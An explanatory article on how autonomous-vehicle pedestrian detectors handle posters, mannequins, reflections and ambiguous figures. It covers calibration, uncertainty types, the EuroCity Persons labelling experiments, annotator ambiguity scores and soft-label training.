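# Uncertainty in autonomous driving perception: pictured people and other pedestrian-like objects outside the trained classes

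## How vehicles classify what they see and what uncertainty adds

An automated vehicle's perception software turns sensor readings into a description of which objects are on the road, where they are and how they move. It assigns each object it finds to one of a short list of classes, such as car, cyclist or pedestrian, with a score for how strongly the sensor data favour that class. Streets also contain objects that look like pedestrians but are not, such as figures on posters, mannequins, statues and reflections in glass, and the list often has no class for them. The software can then assign the wrong class with a high score, and the vehicle acts on the mistake as it would on a correct detection.

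For example, a bus might pull in at a stop on a bend with its long side facing an approaching car. A film advertisement covering that side shows a life-size actor from head to shoes, with his feet just above the road. At forty metres, in full daylight, the car's front camera records a sharp image of him at the edge of the lane the car is about to use.

### From the camera to the brakes

The camera is usually one of several sensors. Waymo (2021), the American robotaxi company, describes a vehicle with cameras, lidar and radar. Cameras pick out visual features such as the colour of a traffic light. Lidar times pulses of laser light to build a cloud of points that gives the distance and shape of objects. Radar measures speed and works in rain and fog. The life-size actor printed on the bus looks almost the same to the camera as a living one, and his height in the image fits a person standing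 where the bus is. Lidar, however, detects a flat panel with no body in front of it. In a similar example from Waymo, the camera finds a stop sign, and lidar helps to show that it is a reflection in a shop front or an advertisement on the back of a bus. Lidar helps less at long range, where only a few laser points land on a figure and a person leaning against the bus may look nearly as flat as the panel.

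A detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in the sensor data and gives each box a class and a score. Detectors commonly produce about a thousand candidate boxes per image (Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues, *FindMeIfYouCan*, 2025). The software discards boxes that score below a threshold and, in many designs, removes overlapping boxes that seem to cover the same object. If a box labelled "person" around the actor remains, tracking software links it to boxes in the following frames and estimates a speed.

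A Waymo talk summarised by AI Engineer (2025) divides autonomous driving into perception of the current world, prediction of its next states, and planning of turns, acceleration and steering. An object's class matters at each stage. Prediction has to allow for a pedestrian at the edge of a lane stepping into it, but not for a panel on a stationary bus doing so. If the forecast includes a man who may walk in front of the car, the planner brakes.

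Production systems no longer keep these steps so separate. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a fast "sensor fusion encoder" that turns camera, lidar and radar data into objects and embeddings, which are lists of numbers carrying more detail than a class name. A vision-language model, which processes images and text together, runs alongside it for rare scenes. Another component predicts what other road users will do and generates trajectories, which a separate validation layer on the vehicle checks. Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026) describes the same arrangement. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* finds the language-model part similar to what Tesla and the British company Wayve describe.

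A vision-language model can describe an object as "a man on a poster", which a classifier limited to a fixed list of classes cannot do, and embeddings may preserve signs of flatness that the label "pedestrian" omits. Whether this would prevent a sudden stop is less clear. Waymo assigns rapid reactions to the encoder, which still outputs objects. Waymo's example for the vision-language model is a burning vehicle that prompts a change of route, a slower decision than an emergency stop.

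### A fixed list of classes

A model's label space is the list of classes it can assign. In *A Review and Comparative Study on Probabilistic Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Feng, Harakeh and colleagues (2020) trained their detectors on seven classes: car, bus, truck, person, rider, bicycle and motorcycle. Waymo's public dataset has a longer list, with 23 categories for individual lidar points, including pedestrian, sign and bus.

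Annotators draw boxes around objects from the listed classes, such as cars and people, in a large set of images, and training adjusts the model until its boxes and classes match theirs. Everything outside the annotators' boxes counts as background, and the model learns to return nothing there. A typical detector ends by computing a raw score for each class and for background, then converting these scores into shares that add up to 1. This conversion, the softmax, raises the number e to the power of each raw score and divides each result by their total. Suppose the raw scores for the printed actor are 4 for person, 2 for background, 1 for bus and 0 for each of the other five classes. The shares are 0.78 for person, 0.11 for background, 0.04 for bus and 0.07 for the rest together. The softmax divides all of the probability among these eight options, which do not include "a picture of a person".

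Background is the closest option to correct, and it is adequate for this poster because the bus already has its own box and the car doesn't need another for the actor. Whether a detector learns to treat posters as background depends on how many appeared in the training images and how annotators handled them, which varies with a dataset's labelling rules. But detectors also classify empty road as background. They return no box in either case, so the later stages cannot distinguish a figure the detector narrowly rejected from empty road.

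According to Montoya and colleagues, a detector can fail dangerously on an object outside its trained classes by assigning it to one of those classes or by ignoring it. Both failures are common. A detector trained on BDD100k, a large collection of American driving images, returned no box on 59% of the images in one test set of unfamiliar objects. When the group sorted unknown objects by their resemblance to the trained classes, similar objects (a fox, for a model trained on dogs) were easier to locate and more often assigned to a known class. Dissimilar objects were mostly missed. A life-size photograph of a person resembles a person about as closely as an object can without being one, so a detector is likely to classify it as a person.

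An obvious fix is to add classes to the list the model is trained on. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, tested a catch-all class on ordinary photographs. They trained a model to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The model put bottles and cans in the catch-all class, since they resemble cups, but failed to do so with hamsters and mice, which are closer to the known classes. They conclude that such a class works only when its training examples resemble what turns up later, and they mention autonomous driving as a field where the unknown objects keep changing. This objection is weaker against a specific class for depictions (pictures of people within the scene), because depictions have a good deal in common and annotators can collect thousands of them. Such a class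 would still leave out mannequins and statues.

### Scores and calibration

A detector gives each class it predicts a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score looks like a probability, but the softmax does not guarantee that it is one. In *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing*, Valdenegro-Toro (2021) ran a widely used detector on a photograph of a meal that he had converted to greyscale. The detector labelled plates of food as persons, with scores of 77% and 81%.

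Calibration is the agreement between scores and frequencies. Kängsepp and Kull (2022), in *Calibrated Perception Uncertainty Across Objects and Regions in Bird's-Eye-View*, put it in terms of pedestrians: if a model predicts a pedestrian with 80% probability a hundred times, there should be a pedestrian in 80 of those cases. To measure it, researchers sort detections into bins by score and compare the average score in each bin with the share of detections that were correct. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps and weights each by the number of detections in its bin:

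ECE = Σ (Nₜ / N) × |pₜ − p̂ₜ|

Here Nₜ is the number of detections in bin t, N is the total number of detections, pₜ is the predicted probability and p̂ₜ is the observed frequency. A result of zero means pₜ and p̂ₜ agree in every bin.

An average of this kind describes a population of detections and can hide errors in a small group. For example, a test set might contain 1,000 "person" detections scored at 0.9, of which 900 are correct, so the bin is perfectly calibrated. If ten of the 1,000 were posters, all ten could be wrong and barely change the total. On a street where half of the figures the same detector scores at 0.9 are printed, about 91% of the other detections would still be correct but none of the posters would be, so a score of 0.9 would correspond to a frequency of about 45%. If the test set had contained no posters, its calibration figure would have carried no information about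 them.

Class scores can become less reliable on new data even for trained classes. Feng and colleagues trained detectors on BDD100k and tested them on two other driving datasets, KITTI and Lyft, counting only cars and people. The class scores were worse calibrated on both. On KITTI, the detectors gave correct detections higher scores than on BDD100k, despite the worse calibration. Those results are six years old, but the problem persists. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) notes that corrections that engineers fit to a trained detector using familiar data fail when the surroundings change. Kängsepp and Kull's methods improve calibration for pedestrians, but they leave inputs unlike the training data for future research.

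### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers usually divide a model's uncertainty by its source. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data. Rain on the lens, dusk, a cyclist who hides the actor's legs, or a distance of 150 metres would all raise it in the bus scene, and more training would not remove it. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites evidence that estimates of aleatoric uncertainty vary with occlusion, distance and image quality. The effect also depends on the sensor. Feng and colleagues found that uncertainty about the position and size of a car's bounding box rose with distance for lidar (correlation 0.55, against 0.09 for the camera) and with occlusion for the camera (0.49, against 0.13 for lidar).

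Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned. *UECP* (2026), a paper on vehicles that share sensor data, attributes it to limited data or gaps in coverage. A detector trained on few images of buses with full-length pictures of people on them should show this uncertainty when it sees such an advertisement. One way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train several copies of a network from different starting points and measure how much their outputs differ. Later work has developed a range of scores based on such comparisons.

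Researchers disagree about how well epistemic uncertainty reveals objects outside the trained classes. Feng and colleagues expect it to be high for an object absent from the training data, and Valdenegro-Toro considers detecting such objects its most important use. Li and colleagues think this expectation is confused. They argue that epistemic uncertainty is about which of the known labels is right, and that it shrinks as the model is trained on more examples of the known classes. When they trained a classifier on airplanes, dogs and trucks, more training data made its uncertainty less useful for detecting images from outside those classes.

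Li and colleagues have the stronger argument about the poster. The detector has learned from many thousands of real people that a head above shoulders above legs means "person", and the photograph has all three. Five copies trained on the same images could easily agree on that label. Aleatoric uncertainty is also low in daylight at forty metres, so both estimates can be small even when the detection is wrong. Either estimate is still useful when the figure is far away or half hidden, or when the copies happen to have learned different cues.

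### Ambiguous, unlisted and unfamiliar objects

A difficult object can have any of three properties that are often conflated. An object is ambiguous if careful human observers disagree about its class when shown the same image. It is out-of-label-space if its true category is not on the model's list, even if anyone can clearly see what it is. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) if it is unlike the training data. A single region of an otherwise ordinary image can be OOD, so *Foundations of Unknown-aware Machine Learning* (2025) treats detecting unfamiliar objects within an image as harder than judging the whole image.

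The table applies the three properties to six cases. It assumes a list that contains "person" and has no class for look-alikes.

| Object | Do observers agree on what it is? | Is its class on the list? | Is it unlike the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a person, by day | Yes | No | Usually not; city images contain many posters |
| Blurred figure at night | No | Yes, if it is a person | Not if the training set has night scenes |
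| Mannequin | Close up, yes; at a distance, often not | No | Rarely in a shop window, probably on a road |
| Statue | Usually | No | Depends on the cities in the training set |
| Passer-by reflected in a window | Usually, if the window frame is visible | No; the person is real but stands elsewhere | Rarely |
| Person in a dinosaur costume | Yes | Yes | Probably |

The costumed person poses the opposite problem to the poster, because the class is familiar but the shape is not. Li and colleagues distinguish the two situations in general terms. Some changes preserve the label, such as replacing a photograph of a cat with a cartoon, and a good model should still give the same answer. Others introduce a new class, so none of the labels the model can choose from is correct. A system that flags everything unusual would treat the costumed person and a fallen wardrobe alike, although only the person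 may step into the road.

The properties also call for different outputs. For the blurred figure, the best output is a set of scores that divide roughly as human observers do. Divided scores are a poor sign of a missing class, however. Li and colleagues compared photographs that had more than one correct label with photographs of classes the model had never learned. Uncertainty barely separated the two groups, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95% of images from known classes. On average, the thresholds also accepted more than 60% of images from unknown classes.

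Another approach measures how far an input lies from the training examples in the model's internal features, the intermediate numbers it computes before choosing a class. Li and colleagues trained a small network on airplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The distance measure scored 0.537, hardly better than chance, because the network had not needed to learn features that separate dogs from cats. The measure could fail to flag a mannequin for the same reason, if training had not required features that separate mannequins from people. The study tested classifiers of ordinary photographs, not road detectors, so the figures may not carry over, but the mechanism does not depend on what the pictures show.

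An object's class also doesn't determine how the car should drive. A statue on a traffic island and a mannequin in the carriageway are solid, so the car must avoid them however it classifies them. A reflected passer-by occupies no space where he appears to be.

### Confidently wrong in two directions

A false positive is a detection of a pedestrian where there is none, such as the box around the printed actor. A false negative is a real pedestrian for whom the system returns no box or a box with another class. The system could do either for the person in the dinosaur costume.

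Valdenegro-Toro writes that a missed object can mean a collision, and that a false detection can stop the car suddenly or disable its automated mode. A sudden stop can injure passengers or lead to a rear-end collision. The motoring site Guessing Headlights reported that John McDermid, a government adviser on autonomous vehicles, has described one such stop in Britain, in front of a bus advertisement.

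Better uncertainty estimates can help the planner choose a path and a speed. Kängsepp and Kull propose that perception systems should report the probability that each detected object is real, along with distributions for its position, shape and path. They also propose reporting the probability that each stretch of road ahead contains an object the system has missed. The probability that an object is real matters most when the car has no path that avoids every detected object and the planner has to choose which detection to discount. The probability of a missed object affects speed, since a car in fog should slow down in case there are pedestrians it has not detected.

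A probability alone would not have prevented the emergency stop in the bus scene. Suppose the planner assigns a penalty of 1 to a needless emergency stop and 100 to hitting a pedestrian. If p is the probability that the actor is real, the average penalty is (1 − p) for stopping and 100p for driving on, so stopping has the lower average penalty when p exceeds 1/101, or about 1%. A system that was 95% sure it was seeing a poster should still brake hard if those were its only options. Uncertainty is most useful earlier, at sixty or eighty metres, when the car can slow gently and collect more frames. During that time the actor stays fixed to the bus panel, and more laser points land on the flat surface around him. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) argues more generally that driving is a sequence of decisions, each of which affects the next, and that an estimate of the model's own ignorance allows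 more cautious decisions. The planner can't use that estimate if the detector applies a threshold first, turning 0.55 into "pedestrian" and 0.45 into nothing.

Training a classifier to give less confident scores to unfamiliar objects can reduce safety if it also gets worse at recognizing familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a classifier to spread its scores across the classes for a set of unrelated images, a common way to improve detection of unknown objects. Its accuracy on distorted versions of the familiar classes fell by more than ten percentage points. On the road, the equivalent loss could affect pedestrians who look unusual, such as a person bent under a load or wrapped in a blanket. A narrower rule that drops any "person" box lying flat against the side of a bus has a similar problem. It would keep the car from stopping for an actor printed in an advertisement, but it could also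 remove a passenger who has just got off and is standing with his back to the advertisement.

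## Posters and reflections in the EuroCity Persons dataset

The EuroCity Persons dataset is a collection of street scenes for training and testing pedestrian detectors. Its annotators labeled pictures and reflections of people as a separate class, so the dataset's makers could count the boxes a detector wrongly drew around these figures and compare them with its other mistakes.

*The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (Braun, Krebs and colleagues, 2018) presented over 47,300 images with more than 238,200 hand-labelled persons. The researchers, from the carmaker Daimler and TU Delft, recorded 53 hours of video with a camera behind the windscreen as they drove through 31 cities in 12 European countries, by day and night and in all four seasons. They kept every 80th frame, or one every four seconds, without further selection, so posters and shop windows appear about as often as a car on those routes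 would pass them.

Annotators drew a box around every visible person, including people who were sitting, lying down or behind glass. They marked ignored regions, which training and scoring leave out, where a figure was under 20 pixels tall, a crowd was too dense to separate, or they doubted that an object was a person. They put depictions, such as large posters, and reflections, such as those in shop windows, in a class separate from people.

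Annotators marked doubtful figures as ignored regions, so the separate class should mostly contain figures that an annotator could recognise as pictures or reflections. These figures are outside the label space of a pedestrian detector. Most are probably not ambiguous, although one annotator's certainty does not establish that several would agree.

### From boxes to a single score

To score a detector, Braun and colleagues first match its boxes to the annotators' boxes. They measure overlap by intersection over union, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. A detection with an overlap above 0.5 is a true positive. If several detections match one person, the highest-scoring one counts as the true positive and the others are false positives. Unmatched detections are also false positives, and unmatched people are false negatives.

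These counts depend on the confidence threshold c, below which the evaluation discards detections. For each threshold there are two rates:

miss rate: mr(c) = fn(c) / (tp(c) + fn(c))

false positives per image: fppi(c) = fp(c) / number of images

Here tp, fp and fn count the true positives, false positives and false negatives. Suppose a test set has 100 images with 500 pedestrians. At a threshold of 0.9, a detector finds 400 of them and draws 10 false boxes, so its miss rate is 20% at 0.1 false positives per image. At a threshold of 0.5, it finds 450 and draws 40 false boxes, so its miss rate is 10% at 0.4 false positives per image. Neither result is enough to rank the detector against another one.

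The log-average miss rate (LAMR) combines nine such pairs into one number:

LAMR = exp( (1/9) × Σ ln mr(c_f) )

The sum runs over nine permitted levels of false positives per image, f, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale from 0.01 to 1. For each level, c_f is the threshold that brings the detector's false positives per image as close to f as possible without exceeding it. The evaluation averages the logarithms of the miss rates at these levels and converts the result back, which gives a geometric mean. Miss rates of 20% and 5% therefore average to 10%, rather than the arithmetic mean of 12.5%. Lower is better, and researchers usually quote the result as a percentage.

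Five of the nine levels allow at most one false box in ten images, so the score depends heavily on a detector's most confident mistakes. If the detector marks a poster as a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.97, removing that false positive requires raising the threshold above 0.97, which also discards every real pedestrian detected with lower confidence. A few very confident false positives can therefore raise the miss rate.

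### Posters among the most confident errors

The group tested four detectors on the daytime images, then analysed the mistakes of one of them, Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions likely to contain an object and classifies each one. The version they analysed had a log-average miss rate of 8.1% on the standard test, which covers pedestrians taller than 40 pixels and less than 40% hidden. A person 25 metres from this camera is about 100 pixels tall, so one 40 pixels tall is roughly 60 metres away.

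At a threshold that allowed 0.3 false positives per image, the things the detector most often mistook for pedestrians included clothes, depictions and reflections. Braun and colleagues also counted 230 supposed false positives that were real pedestrians the annotators had missed. The daytime test set has about 12,000 images, so these were about 6% of roughly 3,600 false positives.

The group also sorted the false positives by type across a wide range of thresholds. Many were localisation errors, such as a second box on the same person or a box that only partly covered someone. These made up about 60% of false positives at a threshold that gave six per image, and about 40% at one that gave 0.004. The rest were boxes on objects that were not people. Depictions and reflections made up a larger share of these as the permitted number of false positives fell, and Braun and colleagues list them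 among the hardest errors to eliminate.

Reducing the number of false positives requires a higher score threshold, which leaves only the highest-scoring errors. For example, posters might account for 50 of 1,000 false positives at a low threshold and four of 20 at a high one. Their share would rise from 5% to 20% because 8% of the posters, but fewer than 2% of the other errors, scored above the higher threshold. A rising share therefore means that depictions and reflections are more common among the detector's highest-scoring errors than among its errors in general. This is inferred from the group's plot, which shows shares against false positives per image rather than scores, but the group also writes that these confusions produce high-scoring false positives.

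The plot shows boxes on depictions and reflections as a share of all false positives. It does not show the fraction of posters that receive a "pedestrian" box, which could be small even if posters accounted for most of the confident errors. The annotations make it possible to measure this fraction too, by using the labelled depictions as a test set.

Braun and colleagues argue that errors in single images overstate the risk on the road, because a vehicle has other ways to reject false detections. Software can check that a supposed pedestrian stands on the ground and has a plausible height. Tracking can remove false positives caused by chance alignments of objects at different distances, because the objects stop lining up as the car moves. An earlier study reduced false positives by up to 37% this way. Stereo cameras, radar and lidar provide further checks.

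A life-size picture of an actor on a bus would pass the checks on height, position and tracking, leaving only the sensors that measure depth to identify it as flat. A reflection may even move at a natural walking pace. The checks work better on a face on a billboard, which is too large and too high up to be a real person's. At a rate of 0.3 false positives per image, about three-quarters of the false positives were shorter than 80 pixels, which corresponds to a person more than 30 metres away, but depictions, reflections and clothes also produced confident errors above that size.

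### False labels that look like pedestrians

In the same study, Braun and colleagues tested how much errors in the training labels affect detection. They corrupted the labels in several ways, retrained a simpler version of Faster R-CNN each time, and measured its log-average miss rate on the unchanged test set.

| Change to the training labels | Amount | Log-average miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 9.4% |
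| False pedestrian boxes at random places | 20% | 9.4% |
| False pedestrian boxes at random places | 50% | 9.9% |
| Real pedestrians' boxes deleted | 10% | 10.2% |
| Real pedestrians' boxes deleted | 25% | 11.7% |
| Boxes shifted by four pixels | 50% | 12.3% |
| False boxes on pedestrian-like objects | 10% | 12.7% |

To find pedestrian-like objects, the group ran another detector, SSD, over the training images at an early stage of its training. They labelled its 11,000 highest-scoring false positives, equal to 10% of the pedestrians in the training set, as pedestrians. This raised the miss rate by 3.3 points, while adding twice as many pedestrian labels at random places had no measurable effect. Braun's doctoral thesis, *Visual Detection and Pose Estimation of Vulnerable Road Users for Automated Driving* (2022), reports slightly different figures but the same increase. The miss rate rose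 from 9.3% to 12.6% with the pedestrian-like labels and did not change when random labels equal to 20% of the pedestrians were added.

A likely reason is that random boxes have no common pattern for the detector to learn, and they land on road, walls and sky, where thousands of correct examples outweigh them. Pedestrian-like objects do share a pattern, so a detector trained to call them pedestrians gives high scores to similar objects in the test images. Keeping false positives at any given level then requires a higher score threshold.

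The experiment shows that a mislabelled object can do far more damage if it resembles a person, so the overall error rate of a dataset's labels is a poor guide to their quality. If annotators mislabel 1% of objects and most of those are posters and mannequins, the harm could be greater than from a larger number of boxes wrongly placed on empty pavement. The experiment does not isolate the effect of posters, because the 11,000 boxes were the ones a half-trained detector had scored highest, and the researchers did not sort them by type. Some were probably depictions, and others may have been poles or clothes.

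### Background, ignored region or separate class

Labelling a poster as a pedestrian is an error. Annotators can justifiably leave it unlabelled (so that it counts as background), mark it as an ignored region, or give it a separate class.

| Label for the poster | What the detector learns from it | What happens if the detector calls it a pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Background | To return no box there | It counts as a false positive, indistinguishable from the others |
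| Ignored region | Nothing | It has no effect on the score |
| Separate class | To tell depictions from people, if training uses the class | Researchers can count it, excuse it or report it separately |

*CityPersons*, by Zhang, Benenson and Schiele, describes an earlier dataset with 5,000 images and about 35,000 persons. Annotators were asked to search each image for "fake humans", including statues, mannequins, reflections and people on posters, and to mark them as areas to ignore. Training takes no background examples from these areas, and the evaluation does not count detections that match them as mistakes. A detector that labelled every poster in the test set "pedestrian" with a score of 0.99 would therefore get the same result as one that rejected them all.

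Ignored regions can keep a detector from learning to treat real people as background. Zhang and colleagues explain that in Caltech, an older American pedestrian dataset, these regions mark places where annotators could not tell whether a person was present and groups they could not separate into individuals. When Zhang and colleagues stopped their detector from treating these regions as background on Caltech, its miss rate fell by 1.3 points. Braun and colleagues found a similar benefit on their own data, where the miss rate rose from 9.4% to 10.9% without ignored regions in training.

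That reason applies poorly to a poster in daylight, because the annotators know that no person is there. A better argument for ignoring posters is that training the detector to treat them as background could weaken its response to the features they share with real people and make it miss more pedestrians. The deletion test in the table above gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. A detector trained on 75% of the data had a miss rate of 10.0%, while one trained on all the images with 25% of the boxes deleted had a miss rate of 11.7%. The group attributes the higher rate to the unlabelled pedestrians, which the detector learned to treat as background. Posters are much rarer than the deleted boxes and differ from real people in their surroundings, so their effect would presumably be smaller.

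Labelling posters as background may also have little effect on how the detector classifies them. Faster R-CNN trains on a small sample of its candidate regions, and most of an image is road, buildings and sky, so few of the background examples will be posters. Hard example mining, which trains a detector on the regions it gets most wrong, should select posters more often. However, it also selects pedestrians whom the annotators missed. In another detector, R-FCN, deleting a quarter of the annotated boxes raised the miss rate by 3.0 points with hard example mining and by 1.7 points without it.

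A separate class avoids both problems in principle. The detector can learn that a poster has a person's shape without treating that shape as background, and it can use differences such as a printed border or a flat panel to tell posters from people. Braun and colleagues proposed training on their depiction and reflection labels in this way but did not test it. Their closest evidence comes from adding riders as a class, which reduced the miss rate of a detector trained only on pedestrians from 11.0% to 10.3% when the evaluation counted a rider labelled "pedestrian" as an error.

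The gain is modest, and posters may be harder to recognize than riders. A rider's bicycle or motorbike is usually in or just below the bounding box, but the evidence that a figure is printed may lie entirely outside it, in the edge of a billboard or the windows of a bus. Braun and colleagues therefore call for networks that make better use of the whole scene. In his thesis four years later, Braun still presents training on the depiction labels as a possible improvement.

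The separate class is useful for evaluation even if the detector never trains on it. The standard EuroCity score counts a "pedestrian" box on a poster as an error, and anyone who prefers the CityPersons rule can use the same labels to ignore such boxes. Applying the EuroCity rule to CityPersons is harder because posters and statues have the same label there. The EuroCity class, as Braun and colleagues describe it, does not include statues or mannequins.

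Such rules make scores from different datasets hard to compare. Braun and colleagues trained and tested one detector on CityPersons and obtained a log-average miss rate of 17.2% with their own limits on the size and visibility of the pedestrians counted. With Zhang and colleagues' limits, the rate was 12.2%. This five-point difference comes from which pedestrians the test includes, and differences in how posters are treated could change the scores further.

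### Later detectors and EuroCity Persons 2.0

Detectors have improved on the EuroCity test since 2018. According to Braun's thesis, by April 2022 the best entry on the public leaderboard had a log-average miss rate of 4.2%, compared with 10.1% for the original Faster R-CNN under the same rules. The leaderboard divides results by the size and visibility of the pedestrians, not by the cause of the errors, so it does not show whether the newer detectors mistake posters for people less often. Posters could even account for a larger share of the remaining errors, if other mistakes were easier to fix.

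According to TU Delft's *Eurocity Persons Dataset Dataset* page, the challenge is closed and its final leaderboard remains online as a fixed snapshot. The leaderboard will not show how often current detectors mistake depictions for people. Approved researchers can still access the images, and they could measure this by running a current detector on the validation set and counting its boxes on depictions.

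*EuroCity Persons 2.0* (2024) is a much larger successor, with over two million images from 29 cities, for detecting people and tracking them through video. Krebs's thesis, *Visual tracking of vulnerable road users for automated driving* (2026), also presents the dataset. Neither work's published summary gives results for depictions or reflections.

The new dataset's labelling method could still mislabel posters. Annotators label only selected frames by hand, and software fills in the frames between them using camera detections, lidar measurements and the car's own motion. This is about 34 times faster than labelling every frame manually. But if the detector labels a poster as a person, the software could repeat the error across many frames, adding false labels of the same pedestrian-like kind that raised the miss rate in the 2018 test. The hand-labelled frames should expose many of these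 errors, because an annotator would not have marked a person there. The three-dimensional position that lidar provides would not be enough to identify a poster, since posters and people both have one.

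## Annotators who disagree whether an object is a person

The published EuroCity labels give each object a single class, so they don't show where annotators would disagree. In *Ambiguous Annotations*, Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues (2024) estimated how strongly people would disagree about each object in the dataset, removed the most disputed objects from the training data, and measured the effect on a pedestrian detector.

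Schwirten and colleagues argue that the image of an ambiguous object does not fully determine its label, even for experts. Research on labelling often treats disagreement as noise, assuming that the image does determine the label and that an annotator who answers differently has made a mistake. Collecting more votes corrects most random mistakes, because the majority outvotes them, but for an ambiguous object it only measures more precisely how divided people are.

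### Blurred figures and waiting cyclists

Annotators may disagree because the image shows a figure poorly. The figure may be distant, blurred, badly lit or mostly hidden behind a parked car. Schwirten and colleagues show one figure from the EuroCity dataset that is so indistinct that nobody could tell from that frame whether it is a person. Following it through the video might settle the question, but public datasets often lack the extra frames. This kind of ambiguity is specific to one image, and the same figure may be easy to identify two seconds later.

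The other source of disagreement is the definition of the classes. Someone pushing a bicycle is a pedestrian and someone riding it is a rider, but a cyclist sitting on the saddle at a red light doesn't clearly fit either definition. Under a widely used rule, the cyclist is a pedestrian if one foot is on the ground. Annotators can't apply this rule when a car or the bicycle hides the foot. The labelling guide could add rules for hidden feet, scooters and pushchairs, but annotators make more mistakes as the guide grows because they can't remember all of it.

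The two sources of disagreement have different consequences for a vehicle. It is unclear whether anyone is there in the case of the blurred figure, while everyone agrees that the waiting cyclist is a person to avoid and the doubt is about how that person will move. A clearly visible poster can only raise doubt from the second source, if the guide fails to say whether "person" includes pictures of people, and adding a sentence to the guide removes that doubt.

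### Computing ambiguity from the answers

Annotators in the experiment answered a single question, whether the object is a human being, with "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". They would all answer "yes" for the waiting cyclist, so the resulting score mostly reflects image quality and does not measure disagreement about whether a person is a pedestrian or a rider.

If y annotators answer "yes", u answer "cannot tell" and n answer in total, the ambiguity α of an object is

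α = 1 − (1 − u/n) × 2 × | y/(n − u) − 1/2 |

The last factor measures how far the definite answers are from an even split. The factor (1 − u/n) shrinks that distance as more annotators say they cannot tell. If nobody gives a definite answer, the last factor is undefined, so the definition sets α to 1.

Suppose six of ten annotators answer "yes", two "no" and two "cannot tell". The share of "yes" among the eight definite answers is 0.75, which is 0.25 from an even split. Doubling this gives 0.5, multiplying by the share of definite answers (0.8) gives 0.4, and subtracting from 1 gives an ambiguity of 0.6. The formula simplifies to 1 minus a fraction, which is the difference between the number of "yes" and "no" answers divided by the total number of answers. Here that is 1 − 4/10.

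| Yes | No | Cannot tell | Ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 2 | 2 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 1 |

The three objects scored 0.6 are quite different. For one, three annotators say the object is not a person. For another, none say this, but most cannot see the object well enough to answer. The score also does not show which way the annotators voted, so a unanimous "yes" and a unanimous "no" both give 0. It is useful for ranking objects by how disputed they are, which is all the experiment required.

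### Training without the disputed pedestrians

EuroCity doesn't include votes from multiple annotators, and collecting them for the whole dataset would have been expensive. Schwirten and colleagues instead used a model that predicts the share of annotators who would give each answer. They support its accuracy by citing an unpublished manuscript that shares an author with their paper. The experiment therefore tests the effect of removing objects with high predicted disagreement.

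They trained one detector on all the EuroCity training data and another on the same data without the objects whose ambiguity was 0.65 or more. With ten annotators, that threshold removes an object when the "yes" and "no" counts differ by three or fewer, so the 6–2–2 object above would narrowly stay in. Both detectors were a lighter version of one of the best detectors on the EuroCity leaderboard. They tested both on EuroCity's validation images, first counting every object and then leaving out the more ambiguous ones.

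Removing the disputed objects from the training data improved the detector's precision, the share of its "pedestrian" boxes that are correct. Recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds, fell slightly in every test. The log-average miss rate improved for most groups of pedestrians. The exception was pedestrians who were 40% to 80% hidden, for whom the detector trained on all the objects had a better miss rate. Heavily hidden people tend to have high ambiguity scores, so the pruning had removed a disproportionate number of them.

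The miss rate can improve while recall falls if the detector makes fewer false detections. It can then reach each permitted level of false positives at a lower score threshold, which keeps real pedestrians it would otherwise discard. When the group inspected the errors, they found that ambiguous training examples had contributed to false detections.

When Braun and colleagues deleted boxes at random, the miss rate rose instead. The choice of boxes to delete evidently matters. It may also matter whether the regions left behind count as background or are ignored, which Schwirten and colleagues do not specify. One would expect higher precision and lower recall from a detector that had learned to treat doubtful figures as background, but ignoring the regions could have the same result.

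They recommend pruning for safety-critical systems after engineers have inspected the disputed objects and checked which kinds of pedestrian would become rare in the data. Engineers could then add examples of those pedestrians by collecting more data or altering existing images. These checks are necessary because someone half hidden by a parked van may be about to step out, and a small loss of recall among such people could outweigh a larger gain in precision.

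### The case for soft labels

Pruning also removes the examples that could train a detector to give uncertain scores. The remaining data contains only clear people labelled "person" and clear background labelled "background", so the detector is not trained to give scores near the middle to the blurred figures it will still encounter on the road. Keeping such figures in the data with a single label is little better, because it trains the detector to give confident scores to objects that annotators were unsure about.

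A soft label keeps the example and records the share of annotators who chose each answer. The 6–2–2 object would have a soft label of 0.75 for "person" if the "cannot tell" answers are set aside. Training adjusts a model to reduce a penalty called the loss, and for a yes-or-no question the usual loss is

loss = −q × ln p − (1 − q) × ln(1 − p)

Here p is the model's score for "person" and q is the label. With an ordinary label of 1, the loss keeps falling as p approaches 1, so training pushes the score towards certainty. With a label of 0.75, the loss is 0.56 at a score of 0.75 and rises to 1.16 at a score of 0.99. The loss is lowest when the score equals the share of annotators who said "yes".

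Collecting several votes per image corrects wrong labels, which improves any model, and experiments with soft labels have often mixed this benefit with that of the soft labels themselves. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two on images of handwritten digits. They recruited 480 annotators, about six per image, who answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. They then trained the same networks on either the full distribution of answers (soft labels) or the majority answer alone. On images that had divided the annotators, LeNet, a small network, reached 69.8% accuracy with majority labels and 73.7% or 74.7% with soft labels, depending on how much weight an "unsure" carried. They consider the improvement in calibration on difficult images more valuable than the gain in accuracy.

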